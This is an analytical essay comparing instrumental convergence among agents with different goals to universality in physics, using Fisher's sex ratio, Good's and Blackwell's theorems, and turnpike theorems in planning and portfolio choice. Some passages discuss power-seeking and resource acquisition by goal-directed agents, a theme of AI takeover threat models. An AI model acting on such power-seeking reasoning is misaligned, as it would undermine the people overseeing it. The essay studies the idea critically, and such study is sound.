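Philosophers also disagree about whether the dependence is causal. Reutlinger argues that it is not, because each step of the renormalization group turns one mathematical description into another, and these descriptions do not precede one another in time as causes precede effects. Sullivan, in *Universality Caused*, replies that the same is true of every abstraction, and that a coarse description can still carry causal information because it describes interactions between parts of a physical system.

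Two of the examples she discusses show why this matters. A father can't divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, and no change in the laws of nature would help him. A helium balloon in an accelerating plane drifts towards the front, and so would a balloon filled with any other gas lighter than air, because they all respond to the pressure gradient in the cabin. This explanation ignores the differences between the gases, but it is still causal, and without the gradient the shared behaviour would stop. If agents with different goals agree for a reason like the one about strawberries, no change in their surroundings can end the agreement, but if they agree for a reason like the one about balloons, it lasts only as long as whatever they are all responding to.

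### Fisher's sex ratio

Batterman and Rice extend their account from physics to biology using R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species produce about as many males as females. Suppose males are rarer than females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has more children than the average female. Parents who tend to have sons gain more grandchildren than other parents, and if the tendency is heritable, it spreads. Males become more common until the advantage is gone. The same argument applies in reverse when females are rarer.

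The mathematics magazine Plus sets the problem up for wasps, since the females of some species can choose the sex of their offspring. Each female has $n$ children, of which a share $x$ are sons, and mating is random. Real male wasps develop from unfertilized eggs and have no father, but the calculation ignores this and gives every child two parents. Let $m$ be the share of males in the whole population. There are $(1-m)/m$ females for every male, so a son has on average that many times as many children as a daughter. If each daughter also has $n$ children, a mother can expect

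$$W(x)=n^2\left[(1-x)+x\,\frac{1-m}{m}\right]$$

grandchildren. At $m=0.4$ a son is worth 1.5 daughters, so the more sons a mother has, the more grandchildren she can expect. At $m=0.5$ the bracket equals 1 for every $x$, and no mixture of sons and daughters does better than any other.

A population can therefore reach the one-to-one ratio even if no mother has equal numbers of sons and daughters. Suppose that some mothers have 30% sons and others 60%, that a child is equally likely to inherit this tendency from either parent, and that fathers carry it without showing it. When nearly all mothers are of the 30% kind, each of them has $1.4n^2$ grandchildren, while each of the rare 60% mothers has $1.8n^2$, so the 60% kind spreads. The change stops when two thirds of the mothers are of the 60% kind, because the differences between mothers then cancel in the total and exactly half of all children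 are sons.

Nothing in this argument repeatedly coarse-grains and rescales, so something else must play the role of the renormalization group. Natural selection is one candidate, since over generations it moves the population towards a fixed point that doesn't depend on the starting ratio. But selection is a real change in the wasps, whereas Saatsi and Reutlinger stress that a renormalization flow corresponds to no physical change in a system. Selection also shows only that the starting ratio is irrelevant, not that a species' size, diet or brood size is.

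In the algebra, brood size enters only through the factor $n^2$, which multiplies every mother's result alike and so can't favour one mixture over another. Deaths among grown sons also cancel. If half of them die after their parents have finished raising them, the survivors have twice as many mates, so the expected number of grandchildren per son raised is unchanged. The resources needed to raise a son do matter. If a son needs twice as much food as a daughter, selection equalizes the total food given to each sex, and the population settles at one son for every two daughters. Counting grandchildren thus separates relevant details from irrelevant ones, as the renormalization group does. But in these cases a detail cancels exactly or not at all, so the calculation gives no rate at which a detail's influence shrinks.

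Lange's objection about direction is no stronger here than it was for fluids. A model population doesn't explain the sex ratio of seals, or the reverse, because the same derivation covers both. His charge of collapse is harder to resist. The premises of the derivation are that every child has two parents, that mating is random, that sons and daughters cost the same, and that parents differ in a heritable way. Every population to which the derivation applies has these features, and they explain the ratio because it follows from them. The irrelevance of other details is a by-product of the derivation, because if the premises suffice, nothing outside them can change the result.

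His point about premises also holds. Fisher's calculation shows why the shared features matter and why brood size doesn't, but it doesn't explain why seals and sparrows both have two parents. Biologists are surely right to regard Fisher's argument as an explanation even without an answer to that question, though on McKenna's view the model can't explain anything until we have one. Batterman and Rice are still right about an important point. A biologist who merely noticed that two species both mate at random would not have explained their sex ratios, because it takes the derivation to show that random mating matters and brood size doesn't.

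A change in the conditions brings out how much depends on the shared features. In some parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in the same place and the offspring mate there before the daughters leave. Brothers then compete with one another for mates, so extra sons are partly wasted. W. D. Hamilton, who studied such cases in the 1960s, found that with $k$ mothers the favoured share of sons is

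$$\frac{k-1}{2k},$$

if one ignores complications in the way wasps inherit genes. The share is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten. A single mother does best with just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Brood size is still irrelevant as long as broods are large, but the ratio has moved because mating is no longer random across the population.

### Two readings of agreement between agents

A similar calculation is possible for agents. Suppose that an agent wants one thing $g$ and nothing else. It assigns the value $v_g$ to getting it, and plan $a$ has a probability $p_g(a)$ of success. A rational agent picks the plan with the largest

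$$v_g\,p_g(a).$$

The factor $v_g$ drops out, as $n^2$ did, because it is the same for every plan. How strongly the agent wants its goal therefore doesn't affect its choice, although relative strengths would matter if it had several goals. The goal itself affects the choice through $p_g(a)$, which also depends on the environment. Two agents with different goals will pick the same plan if their environment happens to make that plan the most likely to succeed for both.

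On one reading of instrumental convergence, the differences between goals cancel out. This requires a process, perhaps a lengthening horizon, that makes $p_g(a)$ depend less and less on $g$. On the other reading, the differences remain, but agents act alike because they share an environment in which the same things are useful, as the balloons share a pressure gradient.

Suppose one agent wants paperclips and another wants to cure a disease, in an economy where money buys both wire and laboratory equipment. Both agents seek money. Then a government abolishes money and rations everything, with separate permits for wire and for laboratory equipment. If the agents both sought money only because it bought what each of them needed, one should now collect wire permits and the other laboratory permits. If the differences between their goals cancel over a long horizon, both should soon seek the same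 thing again, such as influence over the office that issues the permits.

If both agents switched together from money to influence, that would not settle the matter, since the new environment might just contain something else useful to both. Similarly, in physics, going from three dimensions to two changes the exponents of every magnet in the Ising class together, and the microscopic details are irrelevant before and after. A lasting split between the agents would be more informative, although a few such splits would be compatible with cancellation, because the new environment might lie outside the conditions under which differences cancel. If agents often split when their surroundings changed, the shared environment would better explain their earlier agreement.

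Sullivan describes golden moles and marsupial moles, which are not closely related but are both blind and have similar fur and claws. Biologists explain the likeness by causes that both populations share, such as a similar habitat, so it doesn't imply that the two lineages would still resemble each other after a long period above ground. Similarly, if agents observed in only one environment agree because of that environment, adding more agents with more varied goals there will not show whether they would agree elsewhere.

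## In what senses can different goals recommend the same action?

The claim that agents with different goals act alike can mean four things. Under unanimity, an option is at least as good as the alternatives for every goal. Under a majority, this holds for most goals, given some way of counting them. In the limit sense, the differences between the recommended actions shrink as some quantity grows. In the fourth sense, the actions may differ but all fit a coarse description, such as "seeking power". Arbital's definition of instrumental convergence combines a majority with a coarse description, since it requires that the best policies for at least 90% of utility functions fit one such description. Universality in physics is agreement in the limit sense, which a proof of unanimity or of a majority doesn't establish.

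### Information that every goal favours

Unanimity provably holds for free information, though it sounds too strict to be useful. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the east road or the west road. A photographer wants to be on the road it hits, and a courier wants to be on the other one. Each gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, so their utility functions are exactly opposed.

Without a forecast, the photographer and the courier each succeed half the time. A forecast that names the right road 80% of the time raises both success rates to 80%, because the photographer drives to the road it names and the courier takes the other. Both therefore benefit from reading the forecast, even though they then take different roads.

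The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that this holds for any goal. Let $e$ be a possible result of looking, $a$ an action and $U$ the agent's utility function. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathrm{E}[U(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,\mathrm{E}[U(a)\mid e].$$

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, and the left-hand side is the value of looking first, which lets the agent pick a separate action for each result. The agent could still pick the same action every time, so it can't expect to do worse, and it expects to do better if there is some chance that the result will change its choice. The argument holds whatever $U$ is. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

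Good compared looking with not looking, while Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared one source of information with another. A source here is a table that gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone who sees only A's signal can reproduce B's by adding random noise. For example, anyone with the 80% forecast can produce a 60% forecast by reversing it at random one time in three, since $\tfrac23\times0.8+\tfrac13\times0.2=0.6$. Adding noise to the 60% forecast cannot produce the 80% one.

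Blackwell's theorem is that one source is at least as good as another for every utility function and every set of actions exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. A garbling can't be better, because an agent with the original source can always add the noise itself. The converse is harder to prove, but *Natural Abstraction*, an essay on whether different agents will come to use the same concepts, gives a compact proof. The results that an agent can achieve with the first source form a convex set. If the second source allows a result outside that set, a plane separates it from the set, and the direction perpendicular to the plane defines a utility function for which the second source is better. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general result, which Sherman and Stein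 had already proved for experiments with finitely many outcomes.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares a signal that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. If an agent starts at even odds, the first signal moves its probability to 0.8 or 0.2, while the second moves it only to 0.6 or 0.4. Both pairs average 0.5, but the more accurate signal spreads the agent's beliefs further apart, which is useful whatever the agent wants.

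The converse also shows how rarely all goals agree. Suppose a lopsided forecast always names the east road when the storm will hit the east, but also names it in half the cases when the storm will hit the west. The forecast is right 75% of the time, and always right when it names the west road. Suppose also that a second courier has an expensive van. He can stay at home and get 0, or drive the east road and get 1 if the storm misses him and −10 if it hits him. The table gives the best expected utility for each agent.

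| Agent | No forecast | 60% forecast | 80% forecast | Lopsided forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Courier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Courier with expensive van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

No agent prefers the 60% forecast to the 80% one, but the agents disagree about the 80% and the lopsided forecasts, since neither is a garbling of the other. The amount of information doesn't determine which they prefer, since the lopsided forecast carries slightly more (0.31 bits against 0.28) but two of the three agents prefer the 80% one. Whatever its goal, an agent favours a source that contains everything the other source contains. *Natural Abstraction* concludes that if an agent with limited memory can only sort the states into a fixed number of groups, and goals may concern any combination of state and action, then no way of sorting is best for all goals.

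### When free information does harm

Good's theorem holds only if the agent's observation doesn't change what it observes. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is already used up when he needs it.

The agent must also expect to use the information well, by updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule and then choosing the best action given those beliefs. Someone who knows he will believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows should decline to run it. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers rules that distort the Bayesian result in a way that doesn't depend on the signal, and finds that only Bayes' rule itself guarantees that more information never hurts and that it strictly helps in some decision. *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning* (Deimen and Rivera Mora, 2026) studies agents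 who choose what to believe, and finds that more information often fails to help when their choice of beliefs is constrained.

The action a goal recommends can also depend on the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would also take an open box with $1,000 in it. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news of taking them would be, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside. After looking, the agent would take both boxes whatever it had seen, so choosing to look is evidence that the closed box is empty. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends turning down the free look.

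*Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) describes a counterexample that depends on inexact perception. The hand of an unmarked clock points in one of 60 directions, and an observer can tell its position only to within one step. Two bets cost 60 cents each; one pays $1 if the position is odd and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. The observer buys the losing bet at every other position too, so looking is certain to cost 60 cents. The example has to assume that people can't always tell what their own evidence is, because an observer who knew that the evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers dispute this assumption.

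These results also assume a single agent. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, consider agents who act in turn and learn from one another's actions as well as from private signals. One source is better for all of them, whatever their preferences, only if it meets a strictly stronger condition than Blackwell's.

Finally, "every goal" means every utility function that depends only on the action and the state of the world. This excludes some goals, even in the clearest case of instrumental convergence. For example, someone who wants to be surprised by a birthday party has a goal that also depends on what he knows, and free information can spoil the surprise.

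### What most goals recommend

Suppose a left-hand door leads to a room with one object and a right-hand door to a room with three. An agent may go through one door and take one object. Of four goals, each for a different object, three recommend the right-hand door.

This result depends on counting each goal once. If 80% of the agents people build want the object on the left, most of them will go left. *Natural Abstraction* argues that the appropriate weights are our beliefs about which goals a given training procedure will produce. Since nobody knows these weights, the essay studies distributions of goals that satisfy a symmetry, much as the power-seeking theorems count over the orbit of a reward function.

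Majority preferences among goals can also form a cycle. Suppose one goal ranks three options in the order A, B, C, a second in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two of the three goals prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no option is preferred by a majority to both of the others. *Natural Abstraction* finds such cycles among information sources even when every assignment of utilities to outcomes is equally likely. It avoids them by scoring each source separately, for example by its average value over all goals.

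The share of goals that recommend an action can grow without the goals becoming any more alike. With 999 objects behind the right-hand door, 99.9% of the goals recommend that door. The one remaining goal still recommends the left-hand door, and an agent with that goal would lose as much by going right as it would if there were fewer objects there. Under the renormalization group, by contrast, every system in the basin of attraction moves closer to the fixed point, even those that start furthest away.

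### One word for different actions

An agent that makes paperclips buys steel, one that develops a vaccine hires biologists, and a third sells its factory to buy a patent. All three are "acquiring resources", but their actions may have only that description in common.

Once we know which actions a set of goals recommends, we can always group them under one name and say that the goals recommend the same kind of action, even if the actions have nothing else in common. Such a grouping is therefore not evidence that the goals converge. "Power" is especially easy to use this way because it can refer to money, knowledge, allies, weapons or a good reputation, and an agent that gives up one of these usually gains another.

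Choosing the category beforehand is necessary but not sufficient. If a category contains 95% of all possible plans, plans picked at random for each goal would fall in it 95% of the time and pass Arbital's 90% threshold by chance. Arbital's definition requires a simple way of classifying plans, which rules out an arbitrary list but not a broad category. A useful test would specify in advance which actions count, show that they are a small share of those available, and then check what each goal recommends. "Read the free forecast" passes this test in the storm example because it describes one definite act that an agent could easily have declined.

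### Differences that shrink

An example of the limit sense has two robots in a building with a north laboratory, a south laboratory and a shaft. One robot's goal is to end its mission in the north laboratory, and the other's is to end its mission in the south laboratory. A robot can try the door between the laboratories once a day, and the door opens on half the attempts. A robot can also drop into the shaft at any time but can't climb out.

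With $k$ days left, the north robot's chance of reaching its goal is 1 if it is already in the north laboratory, $1-2^{-k}$ if it is in the south laboratory, and 0 if it is in the shaft. For the south robot, the first two values are swapped. With no days left, the laboratory that guarantees success for one robot guarantees failure for the other. With ten days left, the two laboratories give each robot the same chance of success to within one part in 1,000, and both robots should stay out of the shaft.

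This also changes what the robots do. Suppose each robot can choose its starting laboratory, and starting in the north carries a penalty of 0.01. With six days left, the north robot starts there, because the advantage of doing so is 0.016 before the penalty. With seven days left, the advantage is only 0.008, so it starts in the south, as the other robot does.

### What a flow on goals would need

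The robots are simple enough to show all five parts of a renormalization argument. A similar argument about realistic agents would need the same parts.

1. **A defined space of goals.** A robot's goal here consists of three numbers, which are the values it places on ending in the north laboratory, in the south laboratory and in the shaft. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so goals that differ only in these count as the same. Adjusting them corresponds to the rescaling in physics.

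2. **An operation that acts on this space.** The operation here is to step back one day. If $V_k(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ with $k$ days left, then
$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s').$$
The result is again a value for each state, so one can repeat the step, as one can repeatedly add random variables in pairs.

3. **A fixed point.** For both robots, the three values approach 1, 1 and 0, and a further step back leaves these unchanged.

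4. **A proof of contraction.** A contraction brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor at each step. For the robots this factor is one half, because the difference in value between the laboratories halves with each day. This is the rate that a universality claim should supply.

5. **Parameters that label the classes.** A robot that most wants to end in the shaft can get there from anywhere, so its values approach 1, 1 and 1, and it has no reason to stay out. Whether the shaft is a robot's favourite place therefore decides which fixed point its goal reaches.

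Contraction is the hardest requirement because it depends on the environment. If the door between the laboratories is locked, the north robot's values remain 1, 0 and 0 however many days are left. Before any rescaling, a step back can never increase the largest difference between two goals' values, but it can leave that difference unchanged.

The theorems of Good and Blackwell meet only the first requirement. They define a space of goals precisely, but they don't repeatedly transform the goals, and the photographer and the courier are as opposed after reading the forecast as before. Counting the goals in a majority doesn't transform them either. Unanimity is still a stronger guarantee than a limit in one respect, because it holds exactly and immediately, while agreement in the limit is approximate at any finite horizon.

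### Four candidates for the operation

Greater capability could play the role of renormalization in this analogy only if increasing it moved different goals, or the actions they recommend, closer together. Chess engines may play more alike as they get stronger, but they all have the same goal, checkmate, so they are not evidence about agents with different goals.

More data brings agents' beliefs together, but not their goals. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) summarizes a 1962 result by Blackwell and Lester Dubins that rational agents who are not too opinionated will agree if they see enough of the same data. If the photographer and the courier read the same forecasts for years, they will come to agree on the probability of each storm but still take opposite roads.

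More data can, however, change which information agents prefer. With two independent forecasts, the photographer and the courier succeed 80% of the time if both are 80% forecasts and 87.5% of the time if both are lopsided. They now prefer the lopsided kind, as the courier with the expensive van did from the start. Some agents with other goals still prefer the 80% forecasts. For example, an agent who must be nearly certain that the storm will hit the east road prefers them because agreement between 80% forecasts provides that evidence faster.

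More memory doesn't reliably bring agents closer together either. One of the worlds in *Natural Abstraction* works roughly like a machine that delivers any object an agent orders if the agent enters one of two codes correctly. The first code has four possible values, but its keypad fails 1% of the time. The second has five possible values and a keypad that never fails. An agent whose memory can distinguish only four cases should learn the first code, whatever it wants to order, and an agent that can distinguish five should learn the second. All goals favour the same code at each capacity, but the two codes are unrelated. In another of the essay's worlds, all goals favour the same information at a capacity of four, disagree from five to 13, and agree again at 14. These worlds are designed to show what is possible, so they don't prove that capability fails to produce convergence in realistic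 environments, but they do show that the claim that it produces convergence needs an argument about the environment.

**Coarser descriptions of actions.** One can describe an action as "buy steel from this supplier", then as "buy steel", "acquire materials", "acquire resources" and finally "do something". Every goal reaches this last description, the fixed point of the sequence, because it fits any action. Physicists avoid this trivial agreement because they fix the rule for forming blocks in advance, and the block description still predicts large-scale behaviour. A comparable description of agents would predict next year's resources from today's, without anyone knowing what the resources are for. If the prediction requires that knowledge, the coarse description has left out something that matters.

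Averaging over goals resembles the central limit theorem, but it isn't a flow. The average of the photographer's and the courier's utility functions is 0.5 whatever happens, so an agent with that average goal gains nothing from a forecast, although both original agents want one. If we instead average the best results the two agents can achieve, the 80% forecast scores 0.8, which correctly ranks it above no forecast. But this average scores the forecast and leaves each agent's goal unchanged. Averaging the score again returns the same number, so there is no sequence of steps and no rate at which differences shrink.

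One could construct a real flow by repeatedly adding randomly chosen goals in pairs and dividing by $\sqrt2$. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of the combined goals would approach a bell curve. But each combined goal would belong to a committee of agents that grows at every step, so we couldn't use the central limit theorem to predict anything about a single agent that still acts on its own goal.

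A longer horizon is the most promising candidate, because the step back in time turns each agent's goal into values for earlier states, and those values determine what that same agent does. This applies most directly to goals about the final state. If an agent instead gives each day 90% of the weight of the day before, a day 100 days away counts for less than 1/37,000 as much as today, and adding further days hardly changes its plans. Turnpike theorems in economics give conditions under which plans with different end conditions nearly coincide for most of the time.

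## Are there theorems in which differences between goals vanish?

Turnpike theorems are the closest examples. A turnpike is a toll road, and on a long journey it is usually best to join it early and leave it late, even if it doesn't lead straight to the destination. Travellers with different destinations therefore share most of the road. The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow used this comparison in 1958 to describe economies that accumulate capital, building on John von Neumann's work on growth. Other economists and mathematicians later proved similar theorems for agents that decide step by step and for investors. The theorems about investors most closely resemble the renormalization group.

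### Growing first and specializing later

Suppose that an economy contains only steel and grain, that producing either takes some of both, and that the total stock grows fastest when each makes up half of its value. One planner wants the final stock to be 90% steel, and another wants it to be 10% steel. Over a long period, both should keep the stock near an even mix most of the time, because that gives them the largest stock to convert at the end.

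The start and the end of the plan depend on how costly it is to change the mix. Suppose that the growth lost in a year is proportional to the square of the distance from an even mix plus twice the square of that year's change. Let $d_t$ be the share of steel in year $t$, in percentage points above 50. The plan with the smallest total loss satisfies $d_{t+1}+d_{t-1}=2.5\,d_t$, and the solutions of this equation either halve or double each year. If the economy starts with 30% steel and the plan runs for $T$ years, then to a close approximation

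$$d_t=-20\cdot2^{-t}\pm40\cdot2^{-(T-t)},$$

with a plus sign for the planner who wants steel and a minus sign for the one who wants grain.

Halfway through a 20-year plan, the two economies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The gap grows to 10 points three years before the end and 80 points at the end. Each economy is within one point of the even mix from year 5 until six years before the end, which is 9 years of a 20-year plan and 89 years of a 100-year plan. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) states the general theorem that, for any tolerance, the optimal path stays that close to the turnpike except during a fixed number of periods at the start and end, however long the plan is. Lionel McKenzie surveyed the many versions of this result in 1976.

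The planners resemble the agents of the instrumental convergence thesis, since they want different things and spend most of their time building up a stock that neither wants for its own sake. But they differ only in their targets. A planner who also wanted people to eat plenty of grain every year would have a different turnpike, and a longer plan wouldn't bring that turnpike closer to theirs.

### First moves that don't depend on the ending

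A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves among states, and its reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on its current state and action. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the agent may also receive a terminal reward that depends on its final state. In 1968 Shapiro proved, in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, that when the agent discounts later rewards and has enough steps left, its best first action would also be best if the process never stopped. If only one action would be best in the never-ending process, then the best first action is the same for every terminal reward.

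Three taxi drivers can each earn 2 an hour in town or 3 an hour at the airport. Driving between the two takes an unpaid hour, and money earned an hour later counts for 90% as much. The first driver gets an extra 10 for finishing in town, the second gets an extra 10 for finishing at the airport, and the third doesn't mind where she finishes. All three start in town. The second driver leaves for the airport however little time is left, the third leaves if she has at least four hours left, and the first leaves if she has at least seven. With seven or more hours left, all three therefore start by driving to the airport.

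Seven hours would still be enough if the driver who lives in town got an extra 10,000 for finishing there, because she can drive back in the last hour. If the road back is closed, she goes to the airport only if she has at least 10 hours left when the extra is 10, or at least 69 when it is 10,000. Her wish to finish in town doesn't affect her early choice when the road is open, because she can still satisfy it later. With the road closed, she gives up that wish because 10,000 in 69 hours counts for only about 7 now. Only the open-road case resembles instrumental convergence, in which agents choose the same means because those means still serve their different ends.

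The proof relies on a contraction. Stepping back one period multiplies the largest difference between two agents' values by at most the discount factor, which is 0.9 for the taxi drivers. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, then considers $\Delta$, the smallest difference in value between a best action and an inferior one when the horizon is infinite. Once the values for a finite horizon are within $\Delta/2$ of those for an infinite one, none of these inferior actions can be optimal for the finite horizon. For the driver who lives in town and can drive back, $\Delta$ is 0.7, and the argument guarantees that she leaves for the airport with 44 hours left.

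The driver needs only seven hours, far fewer than the guarantee requires. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* explains that such estimates can mislead because the speed at which policies settle depends on differences in value between states, which can settle much faster than the values themselves. When the driver has at least seven hours left, being at the airport is worth exactly 3 more than being in town, although both values are still rising slowly towards their limits.

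Researchers call the smallest sufficient horizon the turnpike integer, and He (2025) derives upper bounds for it. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that in almost all such models the turnpike integer grows without limit as the discount factor approaches certain values. For the taxi drivers, that value is two thirds, where working in town and moving to the airport are equally good in the long run. The driver who lives in town needs a horizon of 14 hours before she will leave at a discount factor of 0.67 and 20 hours at 0.667, and she never leaves at exactly two thirds.

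Without discounting, a contraction is no longer guaranteed. Piunovskiy shows that early decisions still give the best long-run average reward if, for example, the agent has some chance of being in a particular state after exactly a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts and whatever it does. But several decisions may tie for the best average. For example, a sailor might have to choose between two ferries that pay the same and cross a river every hour in opposite directions. If she wants to finish on the north bank, her choice depends on whether the number of hours is even or odd, however large that number is.

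Ties like these limit what the theorems can contribute to instrumental convergence. The taxi drivers agree about the airport because all three want fares, but an agent that cares only about where it finishes gets zero reward along the way. Every decision then has the same long-run average reward, so the theorems exclude none of them.

### Investors with different attitudes to wealth

In the portfolio theorems, agents care only about the final result and still come to act alike. An investor divides wealth $W$ between a safe asset with interest rate $r$ and a risky one that earns $m$ more on average and has volatility $s$, and cares only about the utility $u$ of final wealth. The investor's caution at each level of wealth is the relative risk aversion,

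$$-\frac{W\,u''(W)}{u'(W)}.$$

An investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 would pay about 1% of wealth to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 10% of it. At 3, the investor would pay about 1.5%. If relative risk aversion is $R$ at every level of wealth, then $u$ is a power of wealth (or a logarithm, for $R=1$), and the best share to hold in the risky asset is $m/(s^2R)$, regardless of wealth or horizon.

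Most investors' risk aversion presumably varies with wealth. According to the portfolio turnpike theorem, if investors' relative risk aversion approaches the same $R$ as wealth grows, their portfolios converge as the investment horizon lengthens, however much their risk aversion differs at lower levels of wealth. Jan Mossin proved this for a special family of utility functions in 1968. Hayne Leland, who named the theorem, extended it in 1972, as did Stephen Ross and Nils Hakansson in 1974. *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* (Huberman and Ross, 1983) showed that the optimal policy converges if and only if relative risk aversion does, though the "if" needs important qualifications. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) extended the theorem to markets in which returns are not independent over time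 and investors can't insure against every risk.

One family of utility functions is simple enough to calculate exactly:

$$u(W)=\frac{(W+c)^{1-R}}{1-R}.$$

Relative risk aversion is $RW/(W+c)$, which approaches $R$ as wealth grows. A positive $c$ makes the investor less cautious when poor. A negative $c$ describes an investor whose final wealth must exceed $-c$.

A general formula in Yamamichi (2025), *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, gives the best portfolio. When $r$, $m$ and $s$ are constant, the amount in the risky asset is $m/s^2$ times today's price of a payment equal to $-u'/u''$ at final wealth. For this family, $-u'/u''$ is $(W+c)/R$. The part of the payment that equals final wealth costs $W$ today, and a sure payment of $c$ after $t$ years costs $ce^{-rt}$. The share of wealth in the risky asset is therefore

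$$\frac{m}{s^2R}\left(1+\frac{c\,e^{-rt}}{W}\right),$$

provided that an investor with a positive $c$ may end up to $c$ in debt. The table gives this share for $m=6\%$, $s=20\%$ and $r=3\%$. Shares above 100% mean that the investor borrows.

| Investor | 1 year left | 30 years left | 100 years left | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R=2$, $c=W$ | 148% | 105% | 79% | 75% |
| $R=2$, $c=0$ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
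| $R=2$, $c=-W/2$ | 39% | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| $R=3$, $c=W$ | 99% | 70% | 52% | 50% |

With one year left, the three investors with $R=2$ hold very different portfolios, and the investor with $R=3$ takes more risk than two of them. The effect of $c$ dies out as the horizon grows, so with 100 years left the three hold nearly the same portfolio. The effect of $R$ persists, and the investor with $R=3$ is by then clearly the most cautious.

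### A flow on goals

The step back in time acts on these goals much as a renormalization step acts on a magnet. An investor who starts with the goal $(W+c)^{1-R}/(1-R)$ and plans one year further ahead values present wealth in proportion to

$$\frac{(W+c\,e^{-r})^{1-R}}{1-R}.$$

The result belongs to the same family, so one can repeat the step. At an interest rate of 3%, each year multiplies $c$ by 0.97 and leaves $R$ unchanged. Physicists would call $c$ an irrelevant parameter and $R$ a marginal one. Because $R$ is marginal, like the variance in the central limit theorem, each value of $R$ has its own fixed point. The step also coarse-grains by averaging over the year's possible returns. Ross (1999) calls the policies for constant relative risk aversion the natural "attractors" of all optimal policies.

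Huberman and Ross show that relative risk aversion converges exactly when marginal utility is "regularly varying". If an investor's risk aversion approaches 2, for example, each doubling of wealth eventually divides the value of an extra dollar by four. The same condition holds for the power-law tails that determine which distribution sums of very uneven random variables converge to. In both cases, a function's class depends only on how it behaves at large values. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model with General Utility* (2014) quotes John Cox and Chi-fu Huang's explanation that an investor with a distant horizon puts wealth into claims whose payoffs have no upper limit, so only the investor's attitude to very great wealth affects the strategy at the start.

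It is hard to observe how a utility function behaves at wealth far above today's. Suppose an investor has the utility function $-e^{-aW}$ and a relative risk aversion of 2 at today's wealth. Small bets today would not distinguish this investor from one whose relative risk aversion is always 2. But the first investor's relative risk aversion grows in proportion to wealth, and the share they hold in the risky asset with $t$ years left is $75\%\times e^{-rt}$. That share is 73% with one year left, 30% with 30 years left and 4% with 100 years left.

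The rate of convergence also depends on how $u$ behaves at high wealth. Yamamichi proves that the difference between portfolios usually shrinks exponentially with the horizon, and more slowly if $u$ approaches its power law more slowly. For example, suppose a fund manager maximizes a weighted sum of the utilities of two members with $R=2$ and $R=3$. As the horizon grows, the manager's portfolio approaches the one that the less cautious member, with $R=2$, would choose, because at very high wealth this member still gains much more from an extra dollar than the other does. At an interest rate of 3%, the remaining difference halves about every 23 years if each member receives a fixed proportion of the final wealth, but only every 69 years if the manager divides it to maximize the weighted sum. This isn't convergence of different agents, because the members' own goals haven't become more alike.

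Small differences in $R$ don't always matter either. In the portfolio model they always change the chosen share, because the investor can choose any percentage, but with a finite list of actions, the same action can remain best when risk aversion changes slightly. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner analyse this kind of stability in Markov decision processes in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026).

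### Slow convergence and goals that pay out every year

An investor with $R=2$ and $c=W$ starts about 75 percentage points above the limit and needs 144 years to come within one point of it. In *Portfolio turnpikes*, Dybvig, Rogers and Back (1999) object to the whole approach because such convergence often takes too long to be relevant. The investor needs 144 years because that is how long money in the safe asset takes to grow 75-fold. An agent whose resources grew ten times as fast would need only about 14 years, so the objection is weaker where growth is rapid.

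Dybvig and colleagues also object that there is no convergence when the investor withdraws money for consumption. Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, had already worked out a case that shows why. Suppose the investor has a utility function of the same form for each year's consumption, with $c$ now added to consumption instead of final wealth, and attaches no value to what is left at the end. Merton's formula then gives the share

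$$\frac{m}{s^2R}\left(1+\frac{c\,(1-e^{-rt})}{rW}\right).$$

The term with $c$ now grows with the horizon. If $c$ is 3% of present wealth and the other numbers are as before, with $R=2$, the share is 77% with one year left, 120% with 30 years and 146% with 100. An investor with $c=0$ holds 75% at every horizon. The constant acts like a yearly wage, and Merton shows that an investor treats sure future wages as part of present wealth. A longer horizon adds more of these payments, so the difference between the two investors grows.

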